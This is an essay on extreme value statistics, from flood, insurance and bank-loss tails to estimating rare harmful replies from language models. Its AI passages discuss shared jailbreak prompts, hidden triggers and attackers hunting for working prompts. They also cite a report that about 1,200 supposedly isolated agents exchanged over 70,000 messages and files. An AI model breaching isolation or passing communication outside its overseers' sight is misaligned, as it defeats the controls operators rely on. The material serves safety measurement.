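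Suppose a procedure takes n observations, none above some level x, and returns an upper limit on the probability of exceeding x. The limit must be correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution. A safe distribution that never exceeds x can be turned into a dangerous one by moving a small share p of the probability to a point far beyond x and scaling down the rest evenly. A sample of n from the dangerous distribution contains no value beyond x with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When that happens, the sample can't be told apart from one drawn from the safe distribution, even by its near misses.

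Let q be the chance that the procedure reports a limit below p when it receives safe data. On data from the dangerous distribution it then makes the same report, wrongly, with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿq. That must not exceed 0.05, so

q ≤ 0.05/(1 − p)ⁿ.

The right-hand side is about 0.14 for p = 1/n and about 0.055 for p = 1/(10n). So even when the process is perfectly safe, the procedure can report a limit below 1/n at most about one time in seven, and a limit below 1/(10n) at most about one time in eighteen. The rule of three already gives 3/n, which leaves little room for improvement. Requiring the distribution to be smooth doesn't help, because the displaced probability can form a smooth hump instead of a single point. A useful assumption has to connect the tail beyond the data to the part of the tail the analyst has seen.

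The hydrologist Vít Klemeš described a natural example in *The Improbable Probabilities of Extreme Floods and Droughts* (1989). In eastern Canada, melting snow causes most yearly flood peaks, but occasionally a hurricane reaches the region and causes a flood much larger than snowmelt could produce. A record without a hurricane contains many near misses, all of them snowmelt floods.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem may still apply to such a river. If the hurricane floods have a regular tail, the combined distribution approaches a generalized Pareto curve above a high enough threshold. But that threshold lies among the hurricane floods, where the record has no data. A curve fitted to the snowmelt floods can pass every check and still be wrong about the tail.

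### Critics and defenders

Klemeš regarded a curve fitted to annual maxima as an interpolation formula, useful for summarising the observations but unreliable outside their range. If two rivers had similar records, a standard analysis would give them similar 1,000-year floods, even if one was fed by melting snow and the other by thunderstorms. He saw no physical reason to expect those floods to be similar. He also warned that extrapolation can produce absurd results. An analyst could calculate a million-year flood for the Manitou River, on an island in Lake Huron, although the conditions needed to produce it might make the whole island disappear.

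Klemeš's *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. I* (2000) criticised the claim that more refined mathematics had made extrapolated tails more accurate or credible than those produced by the empirical methods of 50 years earlier. The hydrologist Koutsoyiannis agreed that estimates of hydrological extremes were still highly uncertain almost a century after the first theoretical work on extremes.

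In finance, Diebold, Schuermann and Stroughair (1998), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities in the Use of Extreme Value Theory*, judged the optimism about the method partly appropriate and partly exaggerated. In the same year, Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann gave one reason for doubt in *Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management*. They argued that, for a level the market exceeds once in 100 years, the number of separate 100-year stretches in the record is a better measure of the sample size than the number of data points. By that measure, the English rainfall record, which covers 17,531 days or 48 years, has a sample size of less than one for a 100-year event.

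Christoffersen and his co-authors were still fairly positive about the method. Ordinary curve fitting mainly matches the centre of the data, where most observations lie, and may fit the tail poorly as a result. Extreme value theory avoids this problem. They concluded that extreme value theory helps users draw smooth curves through extreme tails in a way that agrees with strong theory, and that users should not expect more from it.

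Defenders concede much of this. McNeil listed uncertainty in the parameters, the model and the data, and wrote that an extreme value analysis may magnify all three. He answered that another curve might fit the available losses better, but choosing it would be arbitrary, and he would trust its extrapolation less. The Danish table gives him some support. Its estimates vary widely with the threshold, but the two standard curves he fitted to all the data disagree even more, putting the one-in-10,000 loss at 239 and 1,453 million kroner.

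Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky tested tail extrapolation on a simulated series of 99,000 steps in which large movements tend to follow large movements. They fitted a power-law tail to the first 10,000 steps and predicted how often the remaining 89,000 would exceed each of four levels, all beyond anything in the first 10,000. For the lowest level, they predicted a rate of 0.0023 and observed 0.0026. For the highest, they predicted 0.0000109 and observed 0.0000112. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gave a rate of about 5 in 10 trillion for the second-lowest level, which the series exceeded about 16 times.

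The match at the highest level is weak evidence, because a rate of 0.0000112 over 89,000 steps is a single exceedance. The simulated series also has a power-law tail by construction, so the test shows only that the method works when its main assumption is true. Klemeš and the statisticians disagreed about whether that assumption holds for a given river, market or model.

The same three authors opened their article with the yearly loss ratios of earthquake insurance in California, which compare claims with premiums, from 1971 to 1993. The worst was 129.8, in 1989, and most were below 20. In January 1994 the Northridge earthquake struck, and the ratio for that year was 2,272.7. They used the case to argue that insurers need a theory of extremes, but it also shows that 23 years of mostly low ratios can be a poor guide to the next year, whatever curve is fitted to them.

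The disagreement is partly about what decision-makers should do without a reliable number. Klemeš thought that admitting ignorance and using qualitative knowledge of what a river can do generally leads to better decisions than a wrong probability. He wanted hydrologists to study the physical causes of floods instead of refining the curves. The main alternative in finance is the stress test, in which a bank calculates its losses under an imagined disaster. GlobalCapital's *Extreme Value VaR* points out that stress tests cannot cover every scenario and do not show how likely each one is. McNeil suggested combining stress tests with curve fitting by adding hypothetical losses to the record and refitting the curve, as he did with his invented loss of 350 million kroner.

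### Bounds under weaker assumptions

Instead of assuming a generalized Pareto tail, an analyst can make a weaker assumption about the tail's shape and calculate the worst case it allows. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) assumes only that the probability density is convex in the tail, meaning that it falls less and less steeply. The analyst estimates the density near the edge of the data, where observations are still plentiful, and then searches for the convex tail that fits this estimate and makes the event of interest most probable. The resulting probability is a valid confidence limit if the estimate near the edge is one.

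A simple version of the calculation shows how much the weaker assumption raises the upper limit. In the running example, 5% of observations lie above the threshold. Suppose the analyst knows the density and its slope at the threshold exactly, and both match an exponential tail with scale σ. The tangent to the density at the threshold reaches zero one σ further out, and the triangle under it contains half of the 5%. A convex density never falls below its tangent, so at least half of the exceedance probability must lie within one σ of the threshold. The other half could lie arbitrarily far out, so the upper limit on the probability of exceeding 10.8σ is 2.5%, or 25,000 in a million.

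That is about 80 times worse than the rule of three, because this calculation does not use the fact that no observation reached 10.8σ. Moving the threshold outwards reduces the 5% but makes the density there harder to estimate. The paper proves that the worst-case tail for any bounded target is either extremely light or extremely heavy. Convexity is more useful for the probability of landing between two values, such as 4 and 5, because a density that only falls cannot have a hump there.

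*On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) starts from the fitted extreme value model but treats it as possibly wrong, because the assumptions behind extrapolation are difficult or impossible to verify. It looks for estimates of extreme levels that remain valid even if the model is wrong. In the related field of distributionally robust optimisation, the usual method is to consider every distribution within a stated distance of the fitted model and report the worst result across them.

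A common measure of distance is relative entropy. It is the average, over data from the true distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable the true distribution makes each observation than the fitted one does. If the fitted model gives an event probability p, the largest probability q that a distribution within distance δ can give it solves

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = δ.

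A reasonable value of δ for 10,000 observations is 1/10,000, because a sample of that size would hardly be enough to distinguish a distribution that close from the fitted one. The worst case q is about 38 in a million when p is one in a million, and about 12 in a million when p is one in a billion. A thousandfold drop in the fitted probability therefore lowers the robust limit only about threefold, so extrapolating very far into the tail does little to lower the limit.

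The results for the level 10.8σ above the threshold, assuming that none of the 10,000 observations reached it, compare as follows:

| What the analyst assumes | Probability of exceeding the level, per million |
|---|---|
| Generalized Pareto tail, best estimate | 1 |
| Generalized Pareto tail, upper end of the interval for ξ | 26 |
| Any distribution within relative entropy 1/10,000 of the best estimate | 38 |
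| Independent draws, any distribution (rule of three) | 300 |
| Convex density, with known height and slope at the threshold | 25,000 |

The figure of 38 allows for a wrong model but not for sampling error in the fit, so a figure that included both would be higher. It also depends on δ. The 10,000 observations can show that a much larger δ is implausible for the bulk of the distribution, but they provide very little evidence about how far the real tail departs from the curve beyond the largest observation.

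### The banks' one-in-1,000-year loss

Banking regulators once based a legal requirement on this kind of extrapolation. Basel II, which dates from 2004, required banks to hold capital against operational risk, meaning losses from fraud, failed systems, human error and outside events. Brodin and Klüppelberg's *Extreme Value Theory in Finance* describes Basel II as the internationally recognised standard for judging whether a bank holds enough capital. Under Basel II's Advanced Measurement Approach, a bank could calculate the amount with its own model if its supervisor gave permission. The result had to be comparable to the 99.9% level over one year, a yearly loss that the bank would exceed once in 1,000 years on average. The bank needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach, together with data from other banks and expert scenarios.

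A bank that records 200 losses a year has 1,000 after five years. When the tail is heavy, one enormous loss usually accounts for most of a catastrophic year, so the bank needs to know roughly the size of loss that occurs once in 1,000 years, or once in 200,000 losses. If it sets the threshold so that 100 losses exceed it and estimates ξ at 0.5, close to the Danish value, the standard error is 0.15. With σ fixed, the 95% interval for ξ puts the 1,000-year loss between about 33σ and 3,200σ above the threshold. Data from other banks would narrow this range, but only if their losses come from the same distribution.

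The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes these standards, proposed in March 2016 to withdraw the approach. It cited the approach's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' results hard to compare and undermined confidence in their capital ratios. When it confirmed the decision in December 2017, it added that the capital requirements had been too small to cover some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that the nature of those losses, which included misconduct and inadequate systems and controls, showed how hard it was to estimate capital requirements with internal models. A standard formula based on a bank's income and its average losses over ten years replaced the models.

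McNeil's figures make the complaint about comparability unsurprising. If the threshold alone can change the estimate of a one-in-10,000 loss by a factor of two and a half, two banks with identical losses could report very different capital needs, and both could defend their numbers. A bank also gains from the lower figure, since capital is expensive. The misconduct losses resemble Klemeš's hurricane because a few years of ordinary fraud and processing errors contain little information about a fine for mis-selling mortgage securities.

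Supervisors could not have settled the matter by backtesting, that is, by comparing past forecasts with what happened. McNeil and Frey could test their one-in-100 forecasts because they had thousands of trading days, enough for dozens of exceedances. A correct one-in-1,000-year forecast has a 99% chance of passing ten years without an exceedance. A forecast that is ten times too optimistic, where the loss actually occurs once in 100 years, still has a 90% chance. Supervisors would need about 300 years of data to have an 80% chance of rejecting the bad forecast and at most a 5% chance of rejecting the good one.

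Pooling 100 banks over ten years gives 1,000 bank-years but far fewer than 1,000 independent observations, because crises hit many banks at once. Each bank also had its own model, so the pooled test would assess the average model and could not identify a bad one.

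## Independence and stationarity in floods, markets and copies of one model

The intervals for ξ given so far use the standard error (1 + ξ)/√k, which assumes that the k exceedances are independent and come from one unchanging process. Bank losses in a crisis are not independent, and a warming climate may change the process that produces river floods. Both problems also arise with language models, since users copy each other's queries and developers run thousands of copies of the same model.

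### Clusters of extremes

A river that rises above a high level usually stays there for several days. To see how this affects the maximum, imagine a record in which every value occurs five times in a row. A record of n values then contains only n/5 independent ones, so the probability that its maximum is at most x is F(x)^(n/5) instead of F(x)ⁿ. Real records repeat themselves less neatly, and a number that statisticians call the extremal index, written θ, takes the place of 1/5. For a long record and a high level x,

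P(max ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(nθ).

The extremal index θ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that extremes do not arrive in clusters, and a value of 0.2 means that the maximum behaves as if the record were a fifth as long. In most processes 1/θ is the average size of a cluster, the number of exceedances that arrive together, and *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) uses this to derive ways of estimating θ. *On maxima of stationary fields* (2018) gives a version of the formula for measurements spread over a region.

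Suppose x is high enough that a record of n observations is expected to contain one exceedance of it, so 1 − F(x) = 1/n. The chance of no exceedance is then about F(x)^(nθ) = (1 − 1/n)^(nθ), which is close to e^(−θ). If the observations are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. With θ = 0.2 it is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. The expected number of exceedances is still one, but they come in clusters that average five. Clustered failures therefore produce fewer but larger incidents. More generally, the chance that a record with τ expected exceedances contains none is about e^(−θτ), and *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008) defines θ by this limit.

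Clustering also makes an estimate look more precise than it is. In the running example, 500 of 10,000 observations exceeded the threshold, and the estimated ξ of 0 had a 95% interval of ±0.09. If those exceedances came in clusters of five, the sample contains only 100 independent events. The standard error is then 1/√100, or 0.1, and the interval is about ±0.2. With σ fixed, the interval for the once-in-a-million level runs from 4.4σ to 38.5σ above the threshold, compared with 6.9σ to 18.3σ if the clusters are overlooked.

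The usual remedy is to decluster the data, keeping only the highest value from each cluster, and fit the generalized Pareto distribution to those values. In the runs method, the analyst chooses a threshold and a run length r, and treats a cluster as finished once r observations in a row have stayed below the threshold. Dividing the number of clusters by the number of exceedances gives an estimate of θ.

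For example, suppose a river exceeds the threshold on days 3, 4, 6, 20, 21 and 40. With a run length of three days, the clusters are days 3 to 6, days 20 and 21, and day 40. Three clusters among six exceedances give θ = 0.5. With a run length of one day, day 6 becomes a separate cluster and θ is 0.67. With a run length of 14 days, days 3 to 21 form one cluster and θ is 0.33. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) mentions this sensitivity to the run length as a difficulty with the method.

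*Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes* works through an example with squared financial returns, which measure the size of each price movement regardless of direction. The threshold is the level that 5% of the values exceed, and the run length is 10. The 429 exceedances form 134 clusters, so the extremal index θ is about 0.31. Fitting the cluster maxima gives a shape parameter ξ of 0.653 with a standard error of 0.152. If all 429 exceedances had been independent and had given the same ξ, the standard error would have been about 0.08.

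Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, proposed a way to avoid choosing the run length by hand. Their method uses the waiting times between successive exceedances. At a high threshold these times fall into two groups: a share 1 − θ are very short, because they lie within a cluster, and a share θ are long and follow an exponential distribution, because they separate clusters. This mixture leads to a simple estimate,

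θ ≈ 2 × (average waiting time)² / (average squared waiting time).

For independent exceedances, the average squared waiting time is twice the square of the average, which gives an extremal index θ of 1. When most waiting times are short and a few are very long, the average squared waiting time grows relative to the square of the average, and θ falls. With 100 exceedances and an estimate of 0.3, the analyst treats the 30 longest waiting times as the boundaries between clusters. Software documented on RDocumentation repeats the estimate, the declustering and the fit on resampled data, so the final intervals include the uncertainty about where clusters begin and end.

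Declustering often works well for climate data. According to *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024), the remaining observations often have an extremal index θ close to 1, and tests cannot reject the hypothesis that θ = 1. However, an estimate of θ depends on the threshold. In a normally distributed series where each value is correlated with the previous one, exceedances of a moderate threshold cluster, but the clusters shrink as the threshold rises and θ approaches 1. In other processes, the clusters persist at every threshold.

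### Copied queries, paraphrases and copies of one model

The arithmetic for a clean test run assumed that each query is an independent random draw from the pool, which is no longer true when users copy prompts from each other. Consider two deployments of a million queries, each with one expected harmful output. In the first, every query is different and has an elicitation probability of one in a million, so the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%. In the second, users share 1,000 prompts drawn from a wider pool and send each of them 1,000 times. One prompt in 5,000 in that pool has an elicitation probability of 1 in 200, and the others are harmless. If a dangerous prompt is among the 1,000, it produces five harmful outputs on average. The chance of at least one harmful output in this deployment is 18%, as in the calculation with θ = 0.2.

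Copying produces clusters only when the copied prompt is dangerous enough. If users send a prompt c times and its elicitation probability is q, the average number of harmful outputs, given that there is at least one, is

cq / (1 − (1 − q)^c).

If 1,000 copies receive the same prompt and each has a probability q of 1 in 200 of giving a harmful reply, a prompt that produces any harmful replies produces about five on average. If q is one in a million, the average is almost exactly one, because replies are sampled at random and two harmful ones to the same prompt are very unlikely. There seems to be no published estimate of the extremal index θ for chatbot traffic, so it is hard to say which case is closer to reality.

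People who want harmful outputs also have a reason to share the prompts that work. If users send a dangerous prompt ten times as often as a harmless one, the expected number of harmful outputs in the second deployment rises from one to about ten. Copying then changes the average rate as well as the clustering, and θ can't correct for a wrong average.

When a prompt spreads to millions of people, 1/θ also may not equal the average cluster size. *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index* (2018) describes processes where the two differ. A simple case is a process in which half of the expected exceedances occur singly and the other half come in enormous, correspondingly rare clusters. Most records of this process contain only single exceedances, so the average observed cluster size is 1, although θ is 0.5. A developer who has seen only isolated harmful outputs could be in the same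 position before the first widely shared jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training.

Paraphrases cause a related problem in testing. Suppose a developer writes 300 prompts, rewrites each in ten ways and finds no harmful output among the 3,000 replies. With clustering, the chance of a clean run is about e^(−θnp), and setting this to 5% turns the rule of three into

p ≈ 3/(nθ).

If rewording never changes the outcome, θ is 0.1 and the limit is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, while if the outcomes of reworded queries are independent, θ is 1 and the original limit stands. The clean run gives no information about θ, because it contains no failures to cluster. If the developer estimates an elicitation probability for each query, they can use the near misses to estimate how similarly paraphrases behave. Declustering then only requires keeping the highest value from each group,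 because the groups are known in advance. The result applies to the levels in the sample, and paraphrases might behave more or less alike at higher levels.

Running many instances of a single model adds a dependence that has little to do with how users behave. Two instances that receive the same query sample their replies independently, but they share their weights and therefore any flaw in them. Ten thousand instances that answer 10,000 unrelated queries still give 10,000 useful observations about that model, but if they all read the same malicious web page, it may affect thousands of them within minutes. Instances can also influence each other directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in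 July 2026. A test that runs each agent alone cannot reveal clusters that depend on such exchanges.

Whether clustering makes a deployment safer depends on the harm. If a single copy of working instructions for a poison gas would be a disaster, clustering helps, because for a given expected number of harmful outputs, a smaller θ lowers the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one. If a hospital or security team can handle one failure at a time but not 500 at once, clustering makes the deployment more dangerous.

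### The dispute over stationarity

Declustering assumes that the process stays the same over time, a property called stationarity. Engineers throughout the developed world had designed and operated water systems on the assumption that natural systems fluctuate within an unchanging range. If so, the yearly flood peak has a fixed probability distribution that can be estimated from the measured record alone. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that, given the scale of the climate change already under way, stationarity should no longer be the default assumption in assessing and planning for water risks.

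Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that stationarity is immortal. They pointed out that a stationary process changes, often a great deal, while its statistical properties stay fixed, so a changing environment does not prove non-stationarity. They also argued that even a model with changing statistics leaves a random remainder, which the analyst has to treat as stationary.

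Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's practical objection to a model with a trend is that it has more parameters to estimate. If the trend is real and the model describes it properly, the forecast is less biased, but every additional parameter increases the forecast's variance. They wanted engineers to compare the two effects case by case.

A simple case shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose an engineer has 50 yearly values with standard deviation s around their mean, and wants to estimate the mean for a year 50 years after the record ends. If she assumes no trend and averages the record, her standard error is 0.14s. If she fits a straight line and extends it, her standard error is 0.74s. The line gives a smaller expected squared error only if the true yearly trend is larger than the standard error of the estimated slope, which here means the mean rises or falls by more than about half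 of s over the record.

But a record can be too short to reveal a trend worth modelling. Analysts usually accept a trend only when the estimate is at least about twice its standard error. If the true trend is twice the standard error, extending the trend line would clearly improve the forecast, but a test would detect the trend only about half the time. If the true trend equals the standard error, the test would detect it about 17% of the time.

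Montanari and Koutsoyiannis also argue that a non-stationary model needs a known cause that determines how the statistics change over time, such as a record of how much of a river's catchment has become urban. Without one, they would treat the change as additional randomness. For instance, if the yearly values have standard deviation s around their mean, and the mean itself jumps at random each year with standard deviation t, the combined process is stationary with standard deviation √(s² + t²). This works when the mean jumps often enough for the record to show how widely it varies. It works less well when the mean shifts once and stays there, because a record from before the shift contains no information about the shift's size. A developer about to release a new version of a model has the same problem, since the existing record comes from earlier versions.

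In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) re-examined three rivers that other researchers had used to illustrate non-stationary methods: Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North, and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey. They added confidence intervals to the original estimates and examined how much the results depended on the analyst's choice of model. They found that if the analyst infers the form of the trend from the flood record alone, uncertainty about that form can cancel any gain in accuracy, and a wrong form can easily lead to physically inconsistent results. A trend model also assumes that the trend will continue throughout the life of the structure being designed. When the form of the trend is uncertain, they recommend keeping the stationary model and reporting its uncertainty fully.

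Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of “Stationarity is Dead”*, accepted that extra parameters raise the variance and that the random part of a model can be stationary. They said they had meant to declare stationarity dead only for quantities such as annual streamflow. Their main answer was that the flood record should not be the only evidence. Thermodynamics implies that a warmer climate changes the water cycle, even if the change is still too small to distinguish from natural variability. Because the effect is growing, an engineer who waits for a statistically significant trend may build a structure that is too small for the floods later in its life.

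They also noticed that some critics recommended a stationary model with larger uncertainty. They argued that widening the distribution for future years already treats the future as different from the past, so it is non-stationary by their definition.

The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both wanted to combine physical knowledge with statistics, and both rejected a trend fitted to the record alone. They disagreed about how reliable outside knowledge has to be before an engineer uses it. Milly and colleagues conceded that the effect of climate change is harder to predict than the effect of urban growth. Hydrologists can test a forecast about urban growth on the past of the same river or on other rivers, but they have no comparable cases for testing a forecast about the climate. In 2015 Milly and colleagues still didn't think anyone had found a suitable successor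 to stationarity.

### Letting the tail change with known conditions

When the analyst does know what drives the change, there are two standard repairs. The more direct one lets the parameters of the generalized Pareto distribution depend on a covariate, a measured quantity such as the urban share of a catchment. A common choice is

ln σ = a + b·c,

where c is the covariate and the logarithm keeps σ positive. The analyst estimates a, b and ξ by maximum likelihood as before, except that each excess now has its own σ. The exceedance rate ζ can depend on the covariate too.

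Suppose ξ is 0.1, b is 0.01 per percentage point of urban land, and the analyst wants the level that one in 100 exceedances passes. The return-level formula puts this level 5.85σ above the threshold. If the urban share grows from 10% to 50%, σ grows by a factor of e^0.4, or 1.49, and the level's height above the threshold grows by the same factor. The river's return level therefore depends on a forecast of urban growth.

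Letting ξ vary as well is much harder. Suppose the record contains 100 exceedances, half from before some change and half from after, and ξ is near 0. Each half gives an estimate of ξ with a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference between them has a standard error of 0.2, and an analyst could reliably detect only a change of 0.4 or more. Analysts therefore often keep ξ constant, although a change in ξ would matter most for distant extremes.

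Clustering can change with conditions too. The extremal index θ is defined for stationary processes, so a single θ for a whole record may mix periods with different amounts of clustering. *Statistical analysis of clusters of extreme events*, a thesis on climate data, lets θ depend on covariates or vary smoothly over time. Its method builds on Ferro and Segers's waiting times, which it first truncates.

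The second repair suits a process whose scale changes constantly. It is the method that McNeil and Frey applied to stock-market losses, in which a GARCH model updates the forecast variance, the square of the volatility, every day:

next variance = α₀ + α₁ × (unexpected return)² + β × (current variance).

Suppose, for illustration, that returns are in per cent, α₀ = 0.05, α₁ = 0.1, β = 0.85, and the current variance is 1. An unexpected loss of 5% raises the next day's variance to 0.05 + 2.5 + 0.85 = 3.4, which is a volatility of 1.84%. With McNeil and Frey's multiplier of 2.93, the forecast one-in-100 loss rises from about 2.9% for the day of the loss to about 5.4% for the day after. Even if the return on that next day is exactly as expected, the variance falls only to 2.94, so one bad day is followed by a period of large movements.

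McNeil and Frey cite a simulation to show the benefit of fitting the tail to residuals instead of raw losses. In the simulation, each value depends on the previous one and the random shocks have a heavy tail. The raw series and the residuals have the same tail shape in theory, but estimates of that shape from the residuals were much more accurate and stable.

Their backtest also included a version that skipped the volatility model and fitted the tail directly to the raw losses. The table shows how often the daily loss exceeded the forecast one-in-100 level:

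| Series | Days tested | Expected exceedances | Tail fitted to residuals | Tail fitted to raw losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7,414 | 74 | 73 | 86 |
| German share index | 5,146 | 51 | 55 | 59 |
| BMW shares | 5,146 | 51 | 48 | 55 |
| Dollar–pound rate | 3,274 | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Gold | 3,413 | 34 | 25 | 25 |

At this level a statistical test did not reject either version on any series. Over all 15 combinations of series and probability level, it rejected the raw-loss version three times and the residual version never. The raw-loss version is only a little worse on these totals, but they leave out the timing of the failures. McNeil and Frey report that its forecasts tended to fail several times in a row during periods of stress, because it could not respond quickly to rising volatility. Over 30 years, a bank using it would have had roughly the right number of losses larger than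 forecast, but many of them would have come in the same few weeks.

For longer horizons, McNeil and Frey simulated 1,000 possible returns over several days. For each one, they drew residuals at random from the record, replaced the most extreme ones with draws from the fitted tails, and ran the sequence through the GARCH model. They then fitted a second generalized Pareto tail to the 1,000 results. Five-day losses on the S&P 500 exceeded the estimated level 380 times, compared with an expected 371. The method performed better than the common shortcut of multiplying a one-day figure by the square root of the number of days.

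These forecasts cover the next few days. McNeil and Frey distinguish them from estimates of rare events over the long run, such as the daily loss that occurs once in five years, which require the tail of the raw losses over calm and turbulent periods together. A developer needs a long-run estimate to decide whether to release a model. To monitor a deployment day by day, the developer needs short-run forecasts, and could use the recent rate of near misses as McNeil and Frey used recent volatility.

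### Rivers with two kinds of flood

Covariates and volatility models assume that the extremes share one mechanism whose scale varies. In some rivers the largest floods have a different cause from the ordinary ones, like the hurricane floods that Klemeš described in eastern Canada. If the two causes act independently, the year's highest level stays below x only when both kinds of flood do, so

F(x) = F_snow(x) × F_storm(x).

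Suppose the snowmelt floods follow the earlier example with ξ = 0, where the yearly chance of passing 8 metres is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a hurricane reaches the river once in 50 years on average, and that one hurricane in four raises the water above 8 metres. Hurricanes alone then give a yearly chance of 1 in 200, fifty times the snowmelt figure. A 50-year record has a 36% chance of containing no hurricane.

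Snowmelt on the Arkansas River at Pueblo, Colorado, usually produces yearly peaks below 283 cubic metres per second, while summer rainstorms often produce larger ones, according to Roop-Eckart, Sharma and colleagues (2021) in *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments*. The river exceeds that level about once in 11 years, so only about seven of the 81 years in the gauge record, which runs from 1895 to 1975, should lie above it. Roop-Eckart and colleagues added three historical floods, from 1864, 1893 and 1894, and a limit on much older floods based on geological evidence.

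The safety standard requires extrapolating far beyond these data. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which oversees many dams in the western United States, allows an average of one death per 1,000 years of a dam's service. A study estimated that a catastrophic failure at Pueblo would kill between 131 and 376 people, depending on whether it happened by day or night. Water may therefore overtop the dam at most once in 131,000 to 376,000 years, which safety analyses typically round to 400,000. A period of 400,000 years is nearly 5,000 times the length of the gauge record.

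Roop-Eckart and colleagues compared three single distributions with three mixed ones, each of which combines two curves. A mixture of two generalized extreme value distributions, the family that describes rescaled maxima, fit best and raised the assessed risk of water flowing over the dam. The mixture has seven parameters instead of three, so the objection about extra parameters applies here too, and the storm curve depends on very few floods. Hydrologists could not sort the floods by cause, as federal guidelines require, because both kinds occur in summer and many of the recorded peaks have no documented cause. An earlier study that simulated extreme rainstorms over the catchment had concluded that the dam meets the standard. Roop-Eckart and colleagues present their assessment as a teaching example.

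When hydrologists can identify the cause of each flood, they can fit a separate curve to each type. Fischer (2021), in *Comparison of annual maximum series and flood-type-differentiated mixture models*, compared this approach with the classical ones for floods caused by snowmelt, heavy rainfall and long-lasting rainfall. Separate curves justified their extra parameters when a river had many floods a year, when the flood types differed significantly, or both. A single curve may be better for a river with few floods of similar types.

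*Flood peak distributions for the eastern United States* uses records of at least 75 years from 572 stations, and finds that tropical cyclones matter throughout the region but that their share of the mixture of flood causes varies from place to place. An engineer therefore cannot assume that one river's mixture applies to another.

In *Strange floods*, Smith, Cox and colleagues (2018) examined records from more than 8,000 US gauging stations. They measured how unusual each station's largest recorded flood was by dividing it by the flood that the river exceeds once in ten years. According to PreventionWeb's *Meteorological culprits behind strange and deadly floods*, the 1903 flood in Heppner, Oregon, had a ratio of 200, second only to the flood from the 1976 Teton Dam collapse.

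A flood 200 times the ten-year flood does not by itself prove a second cause, because a single heavy tail could produce one. In a pure power-law tail, the m-year flood is (m/10)^ξ times the ten-year flood. With ξ = 0.2, a ratio of 200 would occur about once in three trillion years, which rules out a single tail of that kind. With ξ = 0.5, it would occur about once in 400,000 years at a given station, so we would expect one among 8,000 stations with 50 years of data each. The seasons are better evidence of a second cause. Ordinary yearly peaks across the United States tend to come in winter or spring, but the most extreme floods nearly always come in the warm season, when thunderstorms and tropical cyclones occur, which suggests that different weather causes the two groups.

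Language models may have a similar division. Ordinary users sometimes receive a harmful reply by chance, while attackers search for prompts that reliably produce one. A model might also contain a rare trigger that neither group has found. A developer who can label the queries can fit a separate tail to each group and weight it by that group's share of the traffic. If attackers send 0.1% of queries and their rate of harmful outputs is 10,000 times that of ordinary users, attackers account for about 91% of the harmful outputs. A random sample of 3,000 queries would contain about three from attackers.

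## Finding a graded measure of harm in language models

Peaks-over-threshold needs a graded score for each observation, but a safety test usually records only whether a reply was harmful. If 3,000 replies all pass, the record is 3,000 zeros, with no excesses to fit. To use the method, an analyst has to replace the yes-or-no result with a measure that meets three conditions. It must be continuous, or nearly so, because the generalized Pareto distribution is continuous. It must have a value for harmless cases, since a test of a reasonably safe model contains little else. And the harm must lie at the far end of the scale, so that cases with higher values are closer to it.

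Road-safety engineers have a graded measure of how close traffic comes to a crash. Crashes at a single junction are too rare to count within a few months, so engineers film the traffic and time the near misses. When two cars cross each other's path, the post-encroachment time is the interval between the first car leaving the shared patch of road and the second arriving on it. Every crossing has a value, nearly all are harmless, and an interval of zero is a crash. Suppose a camera records 200 crossings a week with an interval under 2 seconds, and their shortfalls from 2 seconds follow an exponential distribution with a scale of 0.2 seconds. A crash is a shortfall of the full 2 seconds, which has probability e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The engineer would therefore expect a crash about once in two years. That forecast could later be compared with the junction's accident record. It covers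 only this kind of crash, and a driver who falls asleep may cause another kind at a junction with no history of close crossings.

### Judges' scores, costs and scores inside the model

The most obvious graded measure for a language model is the severity score that a judge, usually another model, gives each reply. Angell and colleagues used the judge from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The judge gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. Refusals score 0, so a test that draws only refusals still produces only zeros. A judge that scores from 0 to 100 gives finer grades, but the scale has a ceiling, and a curve fitted to scores near it may reflect that limit more than the harm. It is also unclear whether mildly harmful replies predict severe ones. A model that often gives vague tips about explosives may never give a working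 recipe, which takes knowledge that the vague tips don't require.

Financial loss has no such ceiling, and insurers already record it for every fire. It could measure the harm from a model that places orders or approves refunds, where small mistakes with a known cost are common and large ones are rare. But most of the harms discussed here, such as a recipe for poison gas, cause no financial loss until somebody uses what the model produced.

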